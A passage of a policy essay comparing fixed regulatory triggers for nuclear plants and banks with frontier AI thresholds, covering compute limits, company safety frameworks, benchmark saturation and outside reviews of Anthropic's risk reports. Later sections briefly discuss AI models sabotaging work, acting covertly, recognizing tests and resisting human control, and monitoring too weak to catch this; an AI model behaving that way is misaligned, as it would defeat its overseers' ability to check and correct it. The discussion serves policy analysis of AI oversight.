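| Recovery from long-standing problems | 6 | Davis-Besse (3), Indian Point 2 (2), Cooper |
| Groundwater contamination | 5 | Indian Point (4), Vermont Yankee |
| Safety culture and human error | 4 | Salem and Hope Creek (2), San Onofre, Palisades |
| Inattentive security guards | 1 | Peach Bottom |
| Degrading concrete | 1 | Seabrook |

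The 17 entries cover ten separate episodes, because seven entries renew or repeat an earlier one. Two of the Davis-Besse entries, for example, describe the same 12 months.

Several of these problems had little to do with anything the NRC was counting. At Salem and Hope Creek, neighboring plants in New Jersey, officials worried about whether workers felt free to raise safety concerns. At San Onofre in California, people had made many more allegations about the plant, and the operator had struggled for years to fix known problems. At Indian Point in New York, cracks in a pool for used fuel had contaminated groundwater. In 2012, the NRC used a deviation to pay for extra inspections, analysis and public meetings about Seabrook's concrete, though at other times it inspected the concrete without one.

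The plants recovering from long-standing problems needed deviations for a different reason. The rules at the time ended extra oversight soon after a plant had dealt with its findings, but the NRC wanted to check that the improvements would last.

The clearest false alarm came from the Waterford plant in Louisiana in 2006. The plant had a Red indicator for the availability of its high-pressure emergency cooling system and a Yellow one for the system that removes leftover heat. The Red indicator alone would normally have triggered the Column 4 response. But the NRC evaluated the actual risk as Green, so it applied the Column 1 response instead. The availability indicator, a proxy for risk, was off by three colors. Without a deviation, the NRC would have had to use a lot of inspectors' time on a minor problem.

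The other five reductions had various reasons. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, the NRC skipped a separate inspection of a problem it had already examined. At Perry in Ohio and Monticello in Minnesota, it decided that the plants' problems weren't broad enough for Column 4, although Perry had just failed a follow-up inspection. Browns Ferry stayed in Column 3 for an extra quarter partly because the regional office was too busy to inspect it in time, a less convincing reason. The NRC withheld the memorandum on Oconee because it contained private information.

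Some deviations led the NRC to amend its manual. Following the deviations for Cooper and Indian Point 2, it let regional offices keep some of the stricter oversight for a year after a plant left Column 4. Following the deviation for Davis-Besse in 2005, it extended this to plants returning from a long shutdown under special oversight. The deviations at Salem and Hope Creek contributed to wider changes on safety culture, and the one at Browns Ferry led the NRC to clarify when a cornerstone counts as "repetitive degraded".

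The list, which the NRC last updated in March 2021, has no entries after February 2015. The triggers may have improved, but because of the amendments, some decisions that once needed a deviation no longer do.

The ratio of 17 to 6 suggests that the matrix was more often too weak than too strong, and that officials mainly used this power to be tougher. It doesn't show that they were rarely lenient, because an official who wants to go easy on a plant can rate a problem Green in the first place, with no need for a deviation.

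### A revision of the indicators that the NRC dropped

The NRC's staff set out to improve its triggers before it turned to cutting inspections. Under the plan King described, new indicators would cover more of each cornerstone, and the NRC would keep only the inspections needed for what the indicators couldn't measure. Shortly after starting, the staff concluded that a wholesale revision wouldn't bring the benefits it had expected, and planned instead to review indicators one at a time from January 2026.

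One explanation is that the existing indicators are good enough. They need little interpretation, and operators report them consistently. Industry representatives argued that the NRC can already see detailed plant data and use it to choose what to inspect. Events that could have led to a severe accident have also fallen greatly, which supports this view because the NRC doesn't use the indicators to count them.

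The other explanation is lock-in. Operators have built their reporting around the current indicators, and a new set could turn some Green plants White, so they have good reasons to prefer the old ones even if better ones are possible. Access to more data doesn't fully replace a new indicator, because a number without a threshold doesn't oblige the NRC to do anything. For example, the NRC had access to FirstEnergy's leak data for years.

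Mild lock-in seems the better explanation. The staff gave up too early to learn much about whether better indicators were possible, and the old ones had no direct measure of safety culture, which was a central problem at Davis-Besse. But the NRC has changed other parts of the matrix many times, so it isn't stuck with whatever it chose in 2000. It is more worrying that the NRC went ahead with its 2026 cut in inspections without the better indicators that were supposed to come first.

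### The law that made bank regulators act

Banking offers a larger test, because hundreds of banks have crossed a fixed trigger. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often practiced forbearance, leaving failing lenders open in the hope that they would recover. Forbearance is risky because the owners of a bank with almost no capital have little left to lose. They keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, and the deposit insurance fund pays most of the losses if it doesn't.

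GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with troubled banks. In 37 of the 72 cases it examined, they should have taken stronger measures. Some of the banks in those cases knew what was causing their problems and hadn't corrected it, while others had broken the rules repeatedly. When regulators used their most forceful powers, the banks usually improved.

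Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. The table shows the thresholds that applied when GAO reviewed the law 20 years later. In risk-weighted assets, a risky loan counts more than a safe bond, and "core" capital (officially Tier 1) is mostly shareholders' money.

| Category | Total capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Core capital ÷ risk-weighted assets | Core capital ÷ total assets | Main consequence |
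|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No mandatory action |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Plan to restore capital, limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must choose further measures |
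| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | Shareholders' tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank must pass all three tests to stay in one of the top two categories. A bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5% would be undercapitalized because its third ratio is too low. The 90-day limit does not apply if the bank's regulator and the FDIC, which runs the insurance fund, agree in writing that another course would cost the fund less.

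In 2007 GAO found that regulators generally followed the law by identifying banks that were short of capital, requiring plans from them, and taking steps to close or sell those that couldn't recover. But the economy had been strong, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007.

### 270 failures, and a loss every time

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of fixed capital triggers for banks. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. At the end of the period, another 223 were still short of capital or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Forty-six had closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. Outside this group, 25 more banks failed without ever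 being officially undercapitalized.

The law was supposed to keep losses small by making regulators act early. The median loss to the fund was 27.7% of assets for banks that went through the process and 29.1% for banks that failed without going through it. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, but the difference could be due to chance.

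The problem was largely the choice of trigger. When borrowers stop paying, a bank's capital shrinks only later, as the bank records the losses. Nearly half of the banks that went through the process and failed had spent two quarters or less in the lower categories. Four in ten skipped the undercapitalized stage and first appeared in one of the two categories below it.

Other measures gave much earlier warning. GAO tested a statistical model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, easily sold assets, unstable funding and the concentration of a bank's lending. In early 2008, the model gave banks that later failed without triggering the law about a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

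Regulators already knew which banks were in trouble, so they didn't really need the model. In one sample, they had put 82.5% of the failed banks on their watch lists, typically 631 days before the failure. But they had discretion over what to do next, and they often did little. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before they failed. Later in the crisis, that share fell to about 22%.

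So Congress had limited forbearance only after a bank's capital fell. Before that point regulators could still wait, and many did.

### Did the law help at all?

The comparison of losses includes only banks that failed. It leaves out any that raised more capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which FDIC officials said was common. It also leaves out the 76 banks that recovered or closed at little or no cost, though some of them might have done so anyway.

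Regulators told GAO about other benefits. State officials often faced strong pressure to keep a local bank open, and the law gave them the authority and a procedure for closing it. The 90-day limit gave potential buyers time to study a failing bank's books, which FDIC officials said led to higher bids. The law also gave regulators a backup when a bank fought their other orders.

These are the opinions of the people who use the law, so they aren't strong evidence, but they fit the theory that commitment matters most when a response is painful. Closing a bank is one of the most severe actions a regulator can take, and regulators seem to have valued a rule that required it. GAO surveyed 29 experts from research, regulation and industry, and 23 wanted to modify the law, while only one wanted to abolish it without a replacement.

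### Silicon Valley Bank

In a 2011 report, GAO asked bank regulators to consider triggers other than capital. They considered some but hadn't added any by April 2023, according to *Bank Regulation*, GAO's review of that year's bank failures. By then, Silicon Valley Bank had already failed after a two-day collapse.

The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, whose deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022. It put much of this money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities while interest rates were low. Existing bonds lose value when rates go up, and rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. The bank had classified most of its securities as "held to maturity", and under accounting rules a bank doesn't have to deduct unrealized losses on such securities from its capital.

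The capital triggers gave no warning because they depended on the bank's accounts, which still listed the bonds at roughly what it had paid for them. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee that, at market prices, the bank was probably insolvent by early March 2023. Examiners had given its capital a satisfactory score of 2 in every rating since 2018, according to the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the OIG.

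On March 8 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise $2 billion. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. The next day they asked to withdraw $42 billion, nearly three times the bank's capital. They asked for another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated that the failure cost its insurance fund about $16.1 billion. Even with the right trigger, a rule that gives a bank 45 days to submit a plan couldn't have done much about a run that fast.

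Supervisors had plenty of discretion to act sooner on Silicon Valley Bank. The law lets them treat a bank as if it had less capital when they find unsafe practices, and Kupiec argued that their existing powers were ample. They had also noticed many of the problems. The bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

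The Federal Reserve OIG described several occasions when supervisors decided to wait:

- In early 2021 they planned an informal enforcement action, a memorandum of understanding, over the bank's technology risks and considered lowering its management score, but did neither.
- Later that year they proposed lower ratings, then put off the decision for six months to gather more evidence, partly because an earlier team had just rated the bank satisfactory.
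- In June 2022 a Federal Reserve monitoring team warned about the bank's unrealized losses. Two months later, examiners finally lowered its overall rating, but mainly over its management, and they described its large holdings of cash and bonds as a source of safety.

These supervisors, like the NRC officials who wanted proof of a leak, kept looking for more certainty while the risk grew. Signature Bank also failed that March, and according to GAO, the FDIC didn't substantially lower the bank's rating until the day before.

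After the failures, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers other than capital. Such triggers would probably have helped in 2008, but it is less clear that they would have flagged Silicon Valley Bank. In GAO's 2011 model, a bank with more securities was less likely to fail, because it could sell them to repay depositors, so Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have made it look safer. The model also measured how concentrated a bank's loans were, but much of Silicon Valley Bank's risk came from having so many similar depositors.

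GAO foresaw part of this problem and warned that commercial property loans, which did so much damage in 2008, might not cause the next crisis. It also recognized that a sensitive trigger would force healthy banks to take costly, unnecessary steps. An AI regulator doesn't have the hundreds of failures that bank regulators could learn from when choosing their measurements.

GAO also asked the Federal Reserve to set clearer, measurable criteria for when supervisors must turn a concern into an enforcement action. Such a trigger could depend on how long a bank has left a warning unresolved, whatever the warning is about. No one would have to predict the cause of the next failure, but supervisors would still have to issue the warning.

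## How well have fixed thresholds for frontier AI held up?

Fixed thresholds for frontier AI have a much shorter record than those for banks, because governments and AI companies have used them only since 2023. Compute is still easy to measure, but compute thresholds have become a worse guide to what a model can do. Companies often can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic has withdrawn the strongest response it had promised.

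### What a compute threshold counts

The calculations that a compute threshold counts are simple ones, mostly multiplications and additions. For a language model, engineers usually estimate the total like this:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

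The two best-known thresholds both date from late 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and negotiators for the EU's AI Act settled on 10^25. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. GPT-4's training compute was therefore about twice the European threshold and one-fifth of the American one.

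Researchers had not found that danger begins at either number. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the American figure as a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. The order also set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

### Reaching the same ability with less training

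Better algorithms let developers build an equally good model with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take much less three years later:

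*10^26 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24*

Such a model would be below the European threshold as well as the American one. The estimate is rough, since the researchers' range of five to 14 months for the halving time gives results from about 7 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^25.

One real example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, and turning it into R1 added comparatively few.

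Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most generated by R1, to train a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on the same mathematics problems. A model of that size that DeepSeek trained directly, by trial and error, scored only 47%. A regulator that counted only the smaller model's training compute would miss the compute used to train the stronger model.

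Developers can also use more compute when running a model, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, tested OpenAI's o3 on the first of them. The model scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used 172 times as much compute, although its training compute was the same in both. A threshold based on training compute therefore can't distinguish between a company that uses little compute per answer and one that uses far more.

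A threshold can also cover too many models as it ages. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, many of them no longer near the frontier. Yet the threshold excluded one model that had almost caught up with the frontier.

Two versions of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, each addressed only one of the problems with a fixed compute threshold. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. This performance test would have covered powerful models that needed little compute. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which a model had to exceed *in addition to* the compute threshold. That change would have exempted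 models that had become cheap to train.

### Why compute is still useful

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so it knows early which duties will apply, and a regulator can ask questions while there is still time to change the plan. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that compute is easy to verify and harder to manipulate than other technical measures, such as parameter count.

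The threshold of 10^26 operations is hard to cross by accident or in secret. One Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a company would need to run roughly 30,000 of them for more than three months to reach the threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million. A university laboratory or small start-up can therefore ignore the rule, and a regulator can concentrate on a handful of companies.

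Defenders of compute thresholds, including Schuett and colleagues, mostly want them for this kind of sorting. When used this way, an overinclusive threshold makes a harmless developer do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a model like R1 is a bigger problem, because a developer below the threshold may never have to run the tests that would reveal a dangerous ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. This seems wise for compute, since a lower threshold for training compute still wouldn't count extra computation done when the model is used.

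### If-then commitments

In their safety frameworks, companies have mostly tied their promises to capabilities through if-then commitments, which are escalation rules that a company writes for itself.

Anthropic published an early and influential set of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

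Anthropic's original policy also required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy's safeguards as those that would be required to keep risk at an acceptable level. The promise to pause didn't depend on what other companies did.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it rated high or lower. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" and called for tests to give early warning that a model was approaching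 one.

### Anthropic acts without proof

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it acted as a precaution, although it had not established that the model crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes to block dangerous material.

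Anthropic's experience is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. The company says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it could introduce the safeguards at a reasonable cost. It also acted on suspicion, unlike the NRC officials who wanted proof of a leak at Davis-Besse. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

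But on May 14, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may be right, but a requirement doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can relax it a week before it takes effect.

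The safeguards also worked less well than Anthropic thought. In August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog. The gap led Anthropic to raise its estimate of past chemical and biological risk. Even when a fixed response makes a company install a safeguard, someone still has to check that the safeguard works.

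### How the policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog with the company's reasons for most revisions. The table below lists some of the revisions that changed a threshold, a test or a promised response.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help leads to more testing, but no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability wouldn't require ASL-3 |
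| October 2024 | The company argues that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| October 2024 | The maximum interval between full assessments is six months of improvements to a model after its main training, up from three | Staff were testing often instead of improving the tests |
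| March 2025 | The company no longer has to define tests for the next safety level before its models reach the current one | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
| February 2026 | The company no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do | A pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research requires AI progress as a whole to speed up | If progress is steady, there is a strong case for expecting it to stay steady |

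Nearly every change in the table gave Anthropic more room for judgment. Most of the reasons in the table are sensible, and they match the usual objections to precise rules. Some revisions did make the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for helping state weapons programs in March 2025. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews.

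The threshold for automated research was especially hard to write. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI makes two years' normal progress in one and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, as measured by the compute and algorithms that go into them, the second condition would require an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

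In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a dramatic speedup in its research from AI tools wouldn't count toward one part of its threshold if something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed the research enough to keep overall progress steady. The choice makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI researchers without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

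### The end of the promise to pause

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it gave several reasons for dropping the commitment to pause. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, and to use that evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity", in which models had clearly come close to a threshold but nobody could show that they had crossed it. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

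Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. According to a RAND report on protecting model weights, which Anthropic cited, RAND's highest security standard is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. That standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

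Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The AI commentator Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October 2026 as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed other steps the company had taken for safety at a commercial cost, including its strict biological safeguards and its support for California's AI safety law.

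The episode follows the pattern Kydland and Prescott described. A promise to pause was easy to make in 2023, when no model was close to needing one, but became much less attractive as the possibility got nearer. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise, which was manageable, and dropped the one that could have stopped its business. Similarly, the NRC committed itself most firmly to its mildest responses.

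Not all of Anthropic's reasons count against a government rule. A law covering every major developer would remove the worry, at least within one country, that a careful company would fall behind. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all the leading developers. But a law wouldn't remove the zone of ambiguity, and a regulator with the power to stop a model would still have to decide what to do when tests can't show whether it is dangerous.

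### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's current policy still contains commitments to delay, but they depend on what the company knows about its competitors. The term "highly capable" in these commitments refers to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
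| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation Anthropic seems to expect, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are risky too, its board and the trust must approve the decision. It must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors'.

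When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

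The same revision reduced the four ratings to two thresholds. OpenAI now required safeguards before release for models with "high" capability and during development for models with "critical" capability. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks and moved it to other policies.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision of its safety framework recommended security levels for different capabilities. The company described some of these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. In September 2025 it expanded the framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and added more detail on models that might resist human control. As at Anthropic, the list of risks grew even though some of the promised responses depended on other companies.

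Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has done so give a company that wants to relax them a reason to conclude that the condition has been met, and outsiders may not see the evidence. The clauses have a practical justification, since one company's safeguards don't protect people from another company's model. They also commit the company to less, which makes it less likely to break its promise.

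### Tests that stop being useful

A capability threshold needs a test that can distinguish models above it from models below it. AI tests can lose this ability within months as they become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them or measure how much better the next model is.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules for itself. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment while frontier models scored under 1%, but the results were very different by November.

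| Model and date | Setup | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Standard | Under 1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

Mowshowitz reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC-AGI-3 measures general reasoning, so a high score doesn't mean a model is dangerous. But if a regulator had chosen 50% in March as a distant warning line, models would have passed it within eight months, possibly before the regulator had finished consulting on the rule.

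GPT-6.2 Astra's score also differed by almost 30 points between the two setups, and it would have exceeded a 90% threshold on only one of them. A rule that specified only a score would leave the decision to whoever chose the setup. The standard setup still separates the best models, so ARC-AGI-3 is saturated only in its adapted form.

Tests for dangerous abilities have also been hard to use as fixed thresholds. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the trials finish. A regulator would face the same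 problems with both kinds of test.

Outside testers have run short of hard tests too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones. It still concluded, partly from its knowledge of earlier models and from information that Anthropic supplied, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

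### Expert judgment in place of a numerical line

Anthropic responds to these problems by publishing an argument that the risk is acceptable, instead of relying on a score. Under its 2026 policy, it issues a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether the assessment is good enough. The company says it can't yet specify which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

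In one section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic considers whether models might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and might sabotage important work. It makes its case in eight claims, some of which use words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also warns that they may recognize tests more often than it believes. Anthropic rated the risk of such sabotage "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

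In October 2026, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its training. This reassurance is weak because it will fade as models improve.

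The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No numerical threshold would have revealed this weakness, because nobody had set one for the quality of monitoring.

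Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, whereas an NRC inspector doesn't need the operator's permission to publish a finding. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had been more critical in May, when its review found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). After such a finding, a company that had to satisfy a regulator might have had to provide more evidence or delay a model, but Anthropic had no such obligation.

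METR examined automated research again in November, with much more access to Anthropic's private information. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and described the true figure as more likely to be lower than higher, but called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

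A strict threshold would separate 1.97 from 2, although the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the company's or the reviewer's estimates. Anthropic has a stake in the result because crossing the threshold for automated research would make its models "highly capable" under the policy. It would then have to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and its commitments about competitors could take effect.

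The public can't easily judge the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people who could read all of it remained uncertain.

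METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could judge the level of risk even though it could not say whether the models had crossed the threshold.

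## What do AI laws and proposals fix in advance, and what do they leave to judgment?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and by early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. Most of these laws and proposals specify exactly which companies they cover and how quickly a company must report an accident, but they leave officials far more freedom to decide what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Some researchers think governments should start this way, while others want firmer commitments from the beginning.

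### Beginning with principles

Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments begin with broad principles for safe AI development and make them more specific over time. Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how companies followed the principles, while governments urgently built up their own expertise.

For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues would ask who should specify it and what the maximum level of detail should be. The answers can differ within a single law. For example, a deadline for reporting accidents is easy to write today, but nobody knows enough to write a precise rule for keeping a very capable model under human control. They worked through nine safety practices in this way, including testing models and protecting their weights, and thought that some requirements could already take the form of rules.

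Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices even though their incentives differ from the public's. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can tolerate some legal uncertainty. They accept that a government might do better with more rules if these assumptions are wrong.

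Anthropic rewrote its own thresholds several times in under three years, which supports the worry about detailed rules. The assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices looks less well supported. Even METR's experienced reviewers couldn't determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold, and a new government office would probably find it harder.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related problem with a federal blueprint that would make testing mandatory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would run the tests, which would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute adds that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing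 industry built from scratch.

Others worry more about rules being too detailed than too vague. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, objected to writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He prefers a market of private verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. That would move the judgment from officials to verifiers, but someone would still have to decide what counts as good verification.

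### From an acceptable risk to a capability test

A government that wants a capability threshold has to decide where to set it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting with a risk threshold, which states the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. US aviation authorities, for example, say that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. UK regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and consider the risk broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

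The next step is a risk model, which traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Here is an example with invented numbers. A government decides that AI may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and analysts expect ten people a year to seek a model's help with one. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by about

*0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 percentage points*

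Researchers would look for the test score that corresponds to this much help, and that score would become the capability threshold. If safeguards stopped nine of the ten people, the same risk limit would allow ten times as much help. The threshold and the safeguards therefore have to be chosen together.

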